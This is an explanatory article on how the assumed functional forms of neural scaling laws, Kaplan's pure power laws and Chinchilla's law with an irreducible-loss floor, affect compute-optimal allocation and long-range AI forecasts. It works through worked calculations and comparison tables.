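# How assumed functional forms of scaling laws drive long-range AI forecasts

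## What a scaling law is and how a forecast uses one

A neural scaling law is an equation that relates an AI model's error to the model's size, the amount of training data and the amount of computation used in training. Researchers obtain one by training a series of models of increasing size, recording the error of each and fitting a curve to the results. The best-known early examples come from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), who found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that the error of language models fell along smooth curves, some of which spanned more than seven orders of magnitude.

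AI companies use these equations to plan their next large model, and forecasters use them to estimate when AI systems will reach some level of ability, years or decades ahead. Either way, someone has to choose the equation's shape, called its functional form, before fitting any numbers. Several forms fit the same training runs about equally well but give different predictions far outside the range of those runs, and long-range forecasts depend on those predictions.

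### Tokens, parameters and loss

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A token is a word or a piece of one. Kaplan and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and words in their web text averaged 1.4 tokens each. The model computes its probabilities from its parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. N usually stands for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens.

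Researchers score a model by running it on text that was not in its training data and recording the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. If that probability is p, the surprise is −ln p, measured in units called nats. A token with a probability of one half has a surprise of 0.69 nats, and one with a probability of one in a hundred has a surprise of 4.6 nats. Loss is the average surprise per token, and lower is better. A model that had learned nothing and spread its probability evenly over 50,257 tokens would have a loss of ln 50,257, or 10.8 nats. A model with a loss of 2.4 nats is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eleven equally likely tokens.

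### Power laws

In a power law, multiplying the input by some factor always multiplies the output by a corresponding factor, wherever on the curve one starts. The general form is y = a·x^(−k), and k is the exponent. For models with ample training data, Kaplan and colleagues fitted

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

where L is the loss. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), which is 0.95. The equation gives 2.38 nats for a model with one billion parameters, 2.25 for two billion and 1.99 for ten billion. Every doubling takes off the same 5%, but 5% of a smaller number, and each doubling adds twice as many parameters as the one before. Halving the loss takes about ten thousand times more parameters, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) works out from the same exponent.

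Taking logarithms turns the general form into ln y = ln a − k·ln x, which is a straight line with slope −k. Researchers therefore draw scaling laws on log-log plots, where equal distances along either axis represent multiplication by equal factors.

If a line of this kind is extended far enough, the predicted loss gets arbitrarily close to zero. A real model's loss cannot fall that far, because text is partly unpredictable, and even a perfect reader cannot be certain which word comes next. Many later laws, including the widely used Chinchilla law of 2022, therefore add a constant E, the irreducible loss, and use the power law only for the remainder, the reducible loss. On a log-log plot, the total loss then curves and flattens towards E, though the curve can be hard to see over a short range.

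### Why training compute is about 6ND

The third resource is compute, C, which researchers count in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. For most language models, C is close to 6 × N × D. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, from How To Scale Your Model, derives the six from matrix arithmetic.

Nearly all the computation in a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, consists of multiplying lists of numbers by matrices of parameters. Each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so the forward pass, in which the model produces its prediction, takes 2N operations per token. Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss. At each matrix, the backward pass computes two derivatives, one with respect to the parameters and one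 with respect to the matrix's inputs, which is used to compute the derivatives in earlier layers. Computing each one takes as many operations as the forward multiplication, so the backward pass adds 4N per token. The total is 6N operations per token, or 6ND over D tokens.

The rule leaves out attention, the step in which a transformer compares tokens with one another. Attention takes more compute per token as the text in view gets longer. In a model about 8,000 units wide, it takes as much compute as everything else once the text reaches about 64,000 tokens. Mixture-of-experts models route each token through only some of their parameters, so the rule should count only the parameters used per token. *Universal scaling law* (Bu, Han and colleagues, 2026) analyses one such model, Microsoft's MAI-Base-2, which has 2.8 trillion parameters but activates only 80 billion per token. Microsoft trained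 it on 50 trillion tokens, so its compute is about 6 × (8 × 10¹⁰) × (5 × 10¹³), or 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Counting every parameter would give a figure 35 times too high.

Because C is proportional to N times D, a developer with a fixed compute budget who doubles N has to halve D. The compute-optimal split is the one that gives the lowest loss, and it differs between scaling laws.

### From inputs to a date

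A long-range forecast built on a scaling law has four steps, and an assumption about form enters at each of them.

The forecaster first projects the inputs: how much compute and data developers will have in future years, and how much better their algorithms will be. Forecasters usually assume that compute will grow exponentially, with a constant doubling time. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier estimate that the compute of large training runs doubles about every nine months. At that pace, compute would double about thirteen times in ten years, growing by a factor of roughly ten thousand. Forecasters who expect money, electricity or chips to run short assume instead that growth will slow. Forecasters commonly treat better algorithms as a multiplier on physical compute and call the product effective compute. Using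 a single multiplier assumes that an improvement saves the same share of compute in a small run as in a huge one.

The forecaster then uses a scaling law to convert the inputs into a loss. At this step, the forecaster chooses whether to assume that the loss falls along one straight line on the log-log plot, levels off at a floor, or changes slope.

Few people outside a laboratory care about loss itself, so the third step uses a link function to convert loss into a measure of capability, such as a test score. Scores run from 0 to 100%, and forecasters commonly assume that they follow an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, between those limits. This link is less reliable than the scaling law for loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that extrapolating performance on particular tasks remains difficult even with carefully constructed metrics.

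Finally, the forecaster picks a threshold, such as a score of 90%, and works backwards from score to loss, from loss to compute, and from compute to a year. The loss curve is so shallow that small differences in the fitted curve become large differences in compute. Kaplan and colleagues, for example, obtained an exponent of 0.050 when they fitted loss directly against compute, and 0.054 when they derived it from another of their fits. They called the agreement excellent, and it is as a description of their runs, but halving the loss takes 2.8 times as much compute under the first exponent as under the second. If compute doubles every nine months, that moves the forecast date by thirteen months. The forecaster also assumes that a system that reaches the threshold on the test has the ability that matters in the world.

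Not every forecast uses all four steps. Pimpale and colleagues leave out loss, partly because developers no longer publish the training compute of most leading models. They fit a straight line from a model's release date to its Elo rating, a score based on which of two models' answers people prefer, and then a sigmoid from the Elo rating to a benchmark score. In a test on past data from 38 models, this method had a root-mean-square error of 9.5 percentage points on the scores of leading models. The error was 12.5 points for a sigmoid fitted directly to the release date and 19.7 for the Elo method with compute in place of the date, but the comparison is noisy because there were so few leading models. A sigmoid also needs a ceiling, which they set at 1.67 for RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks on which scores can exceed 1, using the benchmark developers' estimate of the best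 achievable performance. Other forecasters skip the intermediate quantities and fit a curve of capability against time.

### Short and long extrapolation

The choice of functional form matters more the further a prediction is from the training runs used to fit the curve. It matters little in interpolation, where the prediction falls within the range of those runs. For example, almost any smooth curve fitted to the losses of models with 100 million parameters, 10 billion parameters, and a few sizes in between will give a decent estimate of the loss of a model with 1 billion.

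Laboratories use scaling laws to extrapolate over short ranges. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) describes how researchers train small models and extrapolate from them to choose the architecture and settings of a large one. The large model may use a hundred times as much compute as the small ones. The same team keeps the architecture, data and training recipe as constant as it can, and it can check the prediction when the large run finishes.

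MAI-Base-2 shows how well this can go. Microsoft trained a ladder of smaller models, with roughly 0.7 to 7 billion active parameters, and published the law

L(C) = 0.696 + 0.428·(C / 10²²)^(−0.177)

for the loss at the end of training. Bu and colleagues, who work at Meta, combined this law with a general curve for how loss falls during a run, and used the two to forecast MAI-Base-2, at about 130 times the compute of the ladder. Their figure for its final loss was within 0.3% of the true one. The exercise was retrospective, and they set the general curve with the help of the first three of the large run's 95 checkpoints (saved states of the model during training), so it was somewhat easier than a forecast made before training began.

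Results elsewhere are more mixed. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a literature survey that found scaling-law estimates hard to reproduce and those built from small models unreliable. Part of the trouble is that a fit holds for only one family of architectures, one distribution of training data and one training recipe, because all three change the constants (Bryant and Liu, *Practical Scaling Laws*, 2026).

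A long extrapolation extends past the largest existing runs by a factor of ten thousand for a ten-year forecast at the growth rate above, or a hundred million for a twenty-year one. No runs exist at that scale to check the forecast against. Conditions will also change over that time, since developers constantly change their architectures, data and training recipes.

Even a very good fit to existing runs doesn't make up for this, as a small calculation with Microsoft's law shows. The ladder ran from about 2 × 10²¹ to 2 × 10²³ FLOP. The table compares the published law with a pure power law with no floor that matches it exactly at both ends of that range.

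| Training compute (FLOP) | Position | Loss, law with floor | Loss, pure power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²¹ | bottom of the ladder | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| 2 × 10²² | middle of the ladder | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 2 × 10²³ | top of the ladder | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2 × 10²⁵ | 100 times beyond | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| 2 × 10²⁹ | 1,000,000 times beyond | 0.72 | 0.40 |

Within the ladder, the curves never differ by more than about 2%, and a straight line through the middle of the points would come even closer. A hundred times further out, the gap is 12%, which is enough for the MAI-Base-2 result to rule out this power law. A million times further out, the gap is nearly a factor of two. The MAI-Base-2 result doesn't confirm the floor at that distance either, because a curve with a slightly lower floor, or one that changes slope at 10²⁷ FLOP, could match every run so far and still give a different value there.

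The choice of law affects forecast dates much more than it affects predicted loss. Suppose some capability requires a loss of 0.75. Reaching that loss takes 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP under the pure power law and 1.2 × 10²⁷ under the law with a floor, about 140 times as much. If compute doubles every nine months, the difference is more than five years. If the capability requires a loss of 0.69, only the pure power law gives a date, because 0.69 is below the other law's floor.

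Fitting a more flexible equation does not solve the problem. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) explains that when researchers fit a sum of several power laws to a narrow range of small runs, the terms become almost indistinguishable, and slight noise in the measured losses causes severe errors outside that range. Adding more runs of the same size helps only a little. A wider range of sizes helps more, but extending it upward means paying for larger models.

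Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws fit their results well, and none of the trends showed any sign of bending at the upper end. But two of the trends contradicted each other when extended several orders of magnitude past the largest runs. At that scale, one predicted a lower loss for a given amount of compute than was possible, according to the other, with the data such a run would use. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that without a theory behind the laws, "it's difficult to determine in what circumstances they can be trusted."

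## Kaplan's pure power laws

In January 2020 Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published their scaling laws along with advice on how to allocate a compute budget. Later experiments overturned the advice, but for about two years developers used the laws to plan large language models and forecasters extrapolated from them.

### The experiments

Kaplan's team trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Their parameter count, N, excludes the embeddings, the tables that turn each token and its position into a list of numbers, because the trends were cleaner without them. The text came from WebText2, a collection of 20 million web pages whose links on Reddit had earned at least three points. A standard run updated the model's parameters 250,000 times, using a batch of about 524,000 tokens each time. The total was 131 billion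 tokens, or nearly six passes through the full dataset.

The shape of the network turned out to matter very little. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a model with 48 narrower ones and a similar number of parameters. This is why a single number, N, can stand for the whole architecture in the equations:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

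Each equation applies when its resource is the only one in short supply. For L(N), the team trained models of many sizes on the full dataset until they had almost stopped improving. For L(D), they trained one model of about 700 million parameters on subsets of the text until its loss on the test text stopped falling. L(C) gives the loss of the best model size for each compute budget. C is measured in petaFLOP-days (PF-days). One PF-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Halving the loss takes about 1,500 times more data or a million times more compute.

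The evidence for the three laws is uneven. The compute trend spans about eight orders of magnitude and the model-size trend six, but the data trend spans little more than two. The fits that included dataset size were also poor for the smallest datasets. The large constants in the laws have no physical meaning, because they change with the vocabulary used to split text into tokens.

### Model size and data together

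To predict the loss when both size and data are limited, Kaplan and colleagues combined two of the laws:

L(N,D) = [(Nc/N)^(αN/αD) + Dc/D]^αD

Fitting this equation to their runs gave αN = 0.076, αD = 0.103, Nc = 6.4 × 10¹³ and Dc = 1.8 × 10¹³, slightly different from the separate fits. The equation reduces to a power law in N when data is unlimited, because the second term inside the brackets vanishes, and to a power law in D when the model is unlimited. They also wanted the effect of limited data to shrink in proportion to 1/D when D is very large, as simple statistical arguments suggest it should. They called this requirement speculative and defended the equation mainly on the grounds that it fitted well.

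Because both terms sit inside one bracket, a shortage of data raises the loss of a large model more than that of a small one. By this equation, cutting the dataset from 22 billion tokens to 2.2 billion raises the loss from 2.37 to 2.62 nats for a model with 1 billion parameters, and from 2.12 to 2.55 for one with 10 billion. The larger model's advantage shrinks from 0.25 nats to 0.07. To keep the penalty constant, D has to grow as N^0.74, so a model eight times larger needs roughly five times as much data.

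Most later laws dropped this coupling and added a size term to a data term instead. *Skaling* (2026) revived the coupling, with exponents closer to those of the newer laws. On Farseer, a published grid of training runs, its errors in extrapolating to larger models were about a third of those of the additive Chinchilla form.

### How the allocation follows from the learning curves

The advice on spending compute comes from a different equation, which describes how loss falls during training when fresh data never runs out:

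L(N,S) = (6.5 × 10¹³ / N)^0.077 + (2,100 / S)^0.76

S is the number of training steps the run would have needed with very large batches. The size term is the loss the model would reach if training went on forever. The training term is how much further the loss could fall with more steps. For a model of any size, it is 0.31 nats after 10,000 steps and 0.05 after 100,000.

Increasing the batch size B speeds up learning until B reaches a critical size, beyond which larger batches mostly waste compute. Kaplan and colleagues found that this critical size depends only on the loss L and grows as L^(−1/0.21), doubling for every 13% fall in loss.

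A training run uses compute C = 6NBS, so on a fixed budget a larger model gets fewer steps. Making the model 1% larger lowers the size term by 0.077%, but it also leaves 1% fewer steps, which raises the training term by 0.76%. At the best model size these two changes cancel, so the training term is about a tenth of the size term. This holds for every budget, so a developer should stop training when the loss is still about 10% above the value it would eventually reach. Researchers at the time usually trained much closer to convergence. Stopping at 10% rather than 2% above the eventual value reaches the same loss with a model 2.7 times larger, about an eighth as many steps and 65% less compute.

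Since the two terms keep a fixed ratio, both fall in proportion to the total loss. To reach a loss L, N has to grow as L^(−1/0.077), or L^(−13.0), S as L^(−1.3) and B as L^(−4.8). C is proportional to the product of the three, so it grows as L^(−19.1). This gives N ∝ C^(13.0/19.1), or C^0.68. The number of tokens D is B times S, so D ∝ C^0.32.

Kaplan and colleagues reported a slightly higher figure for N from this method, 0.71, and got 0.73 when they fitted a line directly to the best model size at each budget. They settled on the measured value:

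N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27

Under this rule, a developer with 1,000 times more compute should train a model 155 times larger (1000^0.73) on only 6.5 times as many tokens (1000^0.27). Most of the extra tokens should go into larger batches, with the number of training steps rising by only about a quarter. The Chinchilla experiments in 2022 instead supported a nearly even split, which would mean a model about 32 times larger trained on about 32 times as many tokens.

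The result is consistent with L(N) and L(D), even though loss falls faster with data (exponent 0.095) than with parameters (0.076), because L(D) describes a model trained repeatedly on a limited dataset until it stops improving. The allocation assumes that the model always has new text. In that case, the training term shrinks so quickly, with an exponent of 0.76, that a few more steps are enough to keep it at a tenth of the size term.

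The optimal model size is also hard to measure. By the same equations, a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the optimal size needs at most 20% more compute to reach a given loss. Because the compute needed varies so little near the optimum, small flaws in the training runs can considerably shift both the measured optimum and the exponent.

### Why there is no floor

None of these equations contains an irreducible loss. Kaplan and colleagues knew that one must exist, because natural language has entropy, or built-in unpredictability. They left it out because they saw no sign that their models were approaching it. They also compared power laws with other functions, such as logarithms, and power laws fitted far better.

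Nine months later, in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) applied the same methods to images, video and mathematics problems, and this time they included a loss floor in their fits. For images of 16 by 16 pixels, they estimated the floor at 2,013 nats per image from the data trend and 2,023 from the compute trend. They still fitted a pure power law for language, because they could not meaningfully estimate the entropy of text even with their largest models.

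Leaving out the floor changes the exponent as well as the far end of the curve. If the true curve flattens, a straight line fitted to it will be shallower than the decline of the reducible loss. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that fits without the constant dramatically underestimate exponents and match the data much less closely. Nearly all published fits without a floor give a compute exponent of about 0.05, according to the survey in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026). In one case in that paper, adding a floor raised the exponent from 0.067 to 0.120 and the R² from 0.96 to 0.9999. The higher exponent applies only to the reducible loss, so it doesn't mean faster progress overall. A forecaster who uses the straight line will underestimate how fast the reducible loss shrinks and overestimate how far the total loss can fall.

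### Where the laws contradict each other

Kaplan and colleagues traced the contradiction between two of their trends to the slow growth of data in the recommended allocation. They had found that D must grow as N^0.74 to prevent overfitting, which is equivalent to C^0.54. Under compute-efficient training, D grows with an exponent only half as large, so it seemed that efficient runs would eventually overfit even if they never saw the same token twice.

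Comparing losses makes the problem clearer. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" gives the optimal model size as 1.3 × 10⁹ · C^0.73 parameters and the optimal data as 2 × 10¹⁰ · C^0.27 tokens, with each token used once. L(C) predicts the loss of that run, while L(D) gives the lowest loss any model can reach with that many tokens, however large it is and however long it trains. The table shows both losses, calculated from the published constants.

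| Compute (PF-days) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss predicted by L(C) | Lowest loss allowed by L(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 billion | 20 billion | 2.66 | 2.12 |
| 100 | 37 billion | 69 billion | 2.11 | 1.88 |
| 10,000 | 1.1 trillion | 240 billion | 1.68 | 1.67 |
| 1,000,000 | 31 trillion | 830 billion | 1.33 | 1.49 |

(C is the compute a run would need with very small batches. Training at the critical batch size takes twice as much, which is why 6ND comes out at about double the figure in the left-hand column.)

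At small budgets the prediction is well above the limit. But it falls as C^(−0.050), while the limit falls more slowly, as C^(−0.026), where 0.026 is the product of the exponents 0.27 and 0.095. At a million PF-days the prediction is below the limit, which is impossible. Henighan and colleagues pointed out that pure power laws make such a crossing inevitable, because they are straight lines on a log-log plot, and two straight lines with different slopes must meet.

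Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the lines cross at about 10⁴ PF-days, 10¹² parameters, 10¹² tokens and 1.7 nats per token, and warned that these figures could be wrong by an order of magnitude in either direction. The crossing point is sensitive to rounding. When discussing it, they write the number of tokens as 4 × 10¹⁰ · C^0.26 instead of 2 × 10¹⁰ · C^0.27, and with that version the lines meet near 10⁵ PF-days.

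Their more cautious interpretation was that at least one of the laws must fail at or before this point. They also conjectured that the crossing might mark the stage at which a transformer has extracted all the reliable information in text. In that case, 1.7 nats would be a rough estimate of the entropy of language, and the loss would level off there or sooner. They added that progress near such a floor could still matter a great deal, since a small further reduction in loss might greatly improve quality.

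Henighan and colleagues found the same contradiction in their image models and suggested an explanation. When they plotted loss against the number of tokens seen so far, larger models had curves closer to the data trend, L(D). They hypothesized that a sufficiently large model would learn almost everything it could from a token the first time it saw it, so making the model even larger would no longer speed up learning. The compute trend would then bend and follow the slower data trend. They considered this plausible but had not tested it.

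The blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *the scaling inconsistency: openai's new insight*, connected this mechanism to the 10% rule, the allocation's assumption that every run stops 10% above the model's eventual loss. Once a model gets closer than that in a single pass through its data, there is no such stopping point. The argument for putting nearly all new compute into model size then fails, and further progress requires more data.

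For a while, the Chinchilla law of 2022 seemed to give the conjecture about entropy some support, because its fitted floor of 1.69 nats is almost the same as the loss at the crossing. But the law was fitted using different text and a different vocabulary, so the two figures are not directly comparable. A simpler explanation for the crossing is that Kaplan's compute allocation was wrong. If D grows as C^0.5, the limit from L(D) falls as C^(−0.048), nearly parallel to L(C), and with the other constants unchanged the lines don't meet at any budget that a developer could reach.

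### GPT-3 and the models that followed

The crossing seemed remote when the paper appeared, because a standard run of its largest model would take about 14 PF-days, roughly 1/700 of the central estimate for the crossing. Four months later, OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens using 3,640 PF-days of compute, about a third of that estimate.

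OpenAI used Kaplan's scaling laws to design the GPT-3 models, which were much larger than usual and trained on far fewer tokens. The 2.7-billion-parameter version took about as much compute as the earlier 355-million-parameter RoBERTa-Large, because RoBERTa-Large had processed nearly seven times as many tokens. The full GPT-3 still had fewer parameters and more training tokens than the laws implied were optimal. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) converts Kaplan's rule for model size to N = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ · C^0.73, where N is the number of parameters and C is compute in FLOP. For GPT-3's budget, that gives about 510 billion parameters, which would leave compute for only 100 billion tokens.

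Brown and colleagues found that the power law continued for another two orders of magnitude with only small deviations. The version of the compute law that Henighan and colleagues list for language gives a loss of 1.73 nats at GPT-3's compute, almost exactly the loss at which the conjecture predicted progress would end. Differences in training text and context length make this comparison uncertain by a few hundredths of a nat, but the trend showed no sign that progress was about to end.

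Later models went past the estimate. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) lists Gopher with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, and PaLM with 540 billion parameters and 780 billion tokens. By the 6ND rule, Gopher took about 5,800 PF-days and PaLM about 29,000. Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 took about 280,000, beyond even the upper end of the stated range.

Training these models did not test the contradiction, because it arises only if data grows as slowly as the allocation rule prescribes. PaLM was trained on more than twice as many tokens as the rule gives for its compute. MAI-Base-2 was trained on 50 trillion tokens, compared with about 600 billion under the rule.

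### What a forecaster of 2020 would conclude

Someone who took these laws at face value in 2020 would expect loss to keep falling by 11% for every tenfold increase in compute. They would focus mainly on model size, since Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "big models may be more important than big data." They would also expect data to rarely be the limit, because a developer with a thousand times GPT-3's compute would need fewer than 2 trillion tokens, and one with a million times GPT-3's compute would need about 12 trillion. Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors report, released in draft that year, also used scaling laws to estimate how much training a very large model would need.

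*Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, a forecast built on the GPT-3 results, took the crossing into account but treated it as a minor concern. It assumed that models with more than about 10¹² parameters would see each token only once, and used a law in which data could limit the loss. It found no decisive argument that data would not become a bottleneck, but concluded that developers could probably use other web pages, books and video to go at least ten times beyond Common Crawl, the largest public collection of web text. nostalgebraist read the same papers and drew the opposite conclusion, that training on text alone would not remain productive much past GPT-3.

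The disagreement was partly about how much text existed and partly about which curve to extrapolate. L(C) reaches a loss of 1.5 nats at about 93,000 PF-days. If the trend instead follows L(D) after the two curves cross, with tokens still growing as C^0.27, reaching that loss takes about 700,000 PF-days. With compute doubling every nine months, the difference moves the forecast date back by more than two years.

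## Chinchilla's law with a floor

When DeepMind introduced its language model Gopher in 2021, most large laboratories were following Kaplan's advice and putting extra compute into model size. Gopher had 280 billion parameters, 60% more than GPT-3, but was trained on the same number of tokens, 300 billion. In March 2022, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al.) concluded from more than 400 training runs that a model a quarter of Gopher's size, trained on more than four times as much text, would have been a better use of the same compute. Hoffmann and colleagues then trained the smaller model, Chinchilla, to check this. Their advice differs from Kaplan's, and because the equation they fitted to the runs includes an irreducible loss, its long-range predictions differ too.

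### Three estimates of the best split

The runs trained models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters (N) on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens (D). Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to estimate how N and D should grow with compute.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" first used learning curves to estimate how model size and training data should grow with compute. Models of various sizes, up to 10 billion parameters, were trained four times each, with training lengths that differed by up to a factor of 16. The run with the lowest loss was then identified at each of 1,500 levels of compute, C. Power laws fitted to these runs gave N ∝ C^0.50 for the number of parameters and D ∝ C^0.50 for the number of training tokens.

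They then fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and trained models of many sizes at each. On a fixed budget, a very small model has too few parameters to predict the text well and a very large one sees too little text, so a plot of loss against model size, called an isoFLOP curve, forms a valley. They fitted a parabola to each valley to find its lowest point, and the nine lowest points showed the best model size growing with compute as N ∝ C^0.49.

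The third estimate came from fitting a single equation to the final losses of all the runs. It gave N ∝ C^0.46 and D ∝ C^0.54.

These exponents look nearly identical, but the recommended model sizes differ more at larger budgets. At Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly 200 times the largest isoFLOP budget, the learning-curve method gives 67 billion parameters and the fitted equation gives 40 billion. At 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP, they give 1 trillion and about 470 billion.

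Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the gap partly to curvature in their results. At large budgets, the best model size grew more slowly than it would under a single power law, and the procedure for fitting the equation gave more weight to the large runs. All three methods still assume a power law between compute and model size, so Hoffmann and colleagues warned that, because of the curvature, they might still be overestimating the best size for large models.

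### The equation and the split it implies

The fitted equation is

L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, give the last two more precisely as 0.3392 and 0.2849, and the calculations below use those values unless they state otherwise.

E is the loss of an ideal predictor of the text. The size term, A/N^α, is the additional loss of a model that has only N parameters, even after perfect training. The data term, B/D^β, is the additional loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. Because the terms are added, cutting the dataset raises the loss of a large model and a small one by the same number of nats. In Kaplan's equation for N and D, the same cut raises the large model's loss more.

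According to Epoch AI's *Scaling Laws Literature Review*, earlier work in statistical theory often predicted a loss of the form B·D^(−b) + E, where E is a constant and b is 1 or 1/2. The theory therefore supported adding a constant, but the measured exponent of 0.28 is well below both values, so loss fell more slowly with data than the theory predicted.

The compute-optimal split follows from the equation in a few steps. Since C = 6ND, D can be replaced by C/6N, which leaves N as the only unknown:

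L(N) = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(6N/C)^β

Making the model 1% larger lowers the size term by α percent. It also leaves 1% fewer tokens, which raises the data term by β percent. The loss is lowest where these changes cancel:

α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β

With the published exponents, the size term is therefore 0.84 times the data term at every budget. Combining this condition with C = 6ND gives

N_opt = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β))

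D_opt = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)), or about 1.3. The split is close to even because α and β happen to be close to each other. If α were twice β, the same equation would give N ∝ C^0.33 and D ∝ C^0.67.

Substituting N_opt into the size term gives a quantity that falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). Substituting D_opt into the data term gives the same exponent, so the whole reducible loss falls at that rate:

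L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β)) = C^(−0.155)

The compute exponent is smaller than either α or β because compute must be split between increasing parameters and increasing data. Using ten times as much compute removes 30% of the reducible loss, and halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times as much. Kaplan's compute exponent of 0.050 is a third as large, but it applies to the whole loss.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

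The three estimates put the best model size for Gopher's compute budget at 40 to 70 billion parameters. DeepMind chose the upper end, partly because of limits on its data, and trained Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. The table shows the losses the fitted equation predicts for several ways of dividing that budget between parameters and tokens. These losses are calculated from the published constants, not measured.

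| Allocation | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's rule | 800 billion | 120 billion | 0.037 | 0.286 | 2.02 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.053 | 0.221 | 1.97 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.92 |
| Optimum of the equation | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 0.103 | 0.122 | 1.92 |

Gopher's data term is four times its size term, so adding parameters could have reduced its loss only slightly. Compared with Gopher, Chinchilla's smaller size adds 0.03 nats to the loss, while its additional training data removes 0.08.

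Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large collection of test texts. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. On BIG-bench, a varied collection of language tasks, it scored 65.1%, compared with Gopher's 54.4%. On average, a panel of 73 forecasters had expected the best MMLU score to reach 57.1% by June 2022 and 63.4% by June 2023. Chinchilla passed the June 2023 forecast more than a year early, using no more compute than Gopher.

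The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because Chinchilla also had a newer optimizer (the procedure that updates the parameters), a slightly different tokenizer and a different mix of text. Its training data was four times as large and therefore more likely to include some of the test text, so Hoffmann and colleagues put less weight on the language-modelling results. They had only two comparable runs at this scale and none at intermediate scales.

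Even so, Chinchilla's gains over Gopher were large and consistent enough to establish that Gopher was too big for its compute budget. They are much weaker evidence about the shape of the equation. In the table, the losses for Chinchilla and the optimum differ by only 0.002 nats, so the test couldn't show whether 40 or 70 billion parameters was better. It didn't test the floor either, because many equations without one also favour more data.

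### Why Kaplan's allocation differed

Both teams trained similar transformers on web text, but one found N ∝ C^0.73 and the other found roughly N ∝ C^0.50. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually raise it from zero during a short warmup and then lower it gradually, because the loss falls further when the final steps are small.

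Kaplan's team used the same learning-rate schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for every model. After 10 billion tokens, the learning rate was therefore still high, and the loss was higher than it would have been with a schedule designed to end there. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that these inflated losses made short training runs look less effective than they were and contributed to the advice to favour model size. They showed that a mismatched schedule raises the loss, but not that it changes the exponent.

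Pearce and Song found a simpler explanation in how the teams counted parameters. Kaplan's team left out the embeddings, while Hoffmann's included them. Embeddings grow with a model's width, roughly as the cube root of the other parameters, so their share of the total shrinks as models get larger. By Pearce and Song's formula, a model with 1 million other parameters has nearly 5 million in its embeddings, while one with 1 billion has only 47 million. The second model is therefore 1,000 times as large as the first on Kaplan's count, but only about 180 times as large on Hoffmann's.

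To see whether this was enough to explain the gap, they simulated Kaplan's study using Hoffmann's law. They generated learning curves for 20 hypothetical models, from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, and excluded embeddings from both size and compute. The best model size grew as C^0.74 with Hoffmann's published constants, and as C^0.78 with constants from a later re-analysis of his data. They also trained five real models, all with under 5 million parameters. These runs gave an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they excluded embeddings.

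In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced Kaplan's result and then removed its suspected flaws. They used more than 900 training runs, with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters and two datasets. Their starting point was higher than 0.73 because Kaplan's raw measurements had given 0.88. Kaplan's team got 0.73 by estimating how much compute each run would have needed with smaller batches.

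| Setup | Exponent for N, OpenWebText2 | Exponent for N, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's setup | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Counting the output layer's compute | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Also shortening the warmup | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Also matching learning-rate decay to each budget | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Tuning the optimizer for each model size, without decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The output layer turns a model's internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan's count omitted it, which understated compute by about 10% for the largest models and 90% for the smallest.

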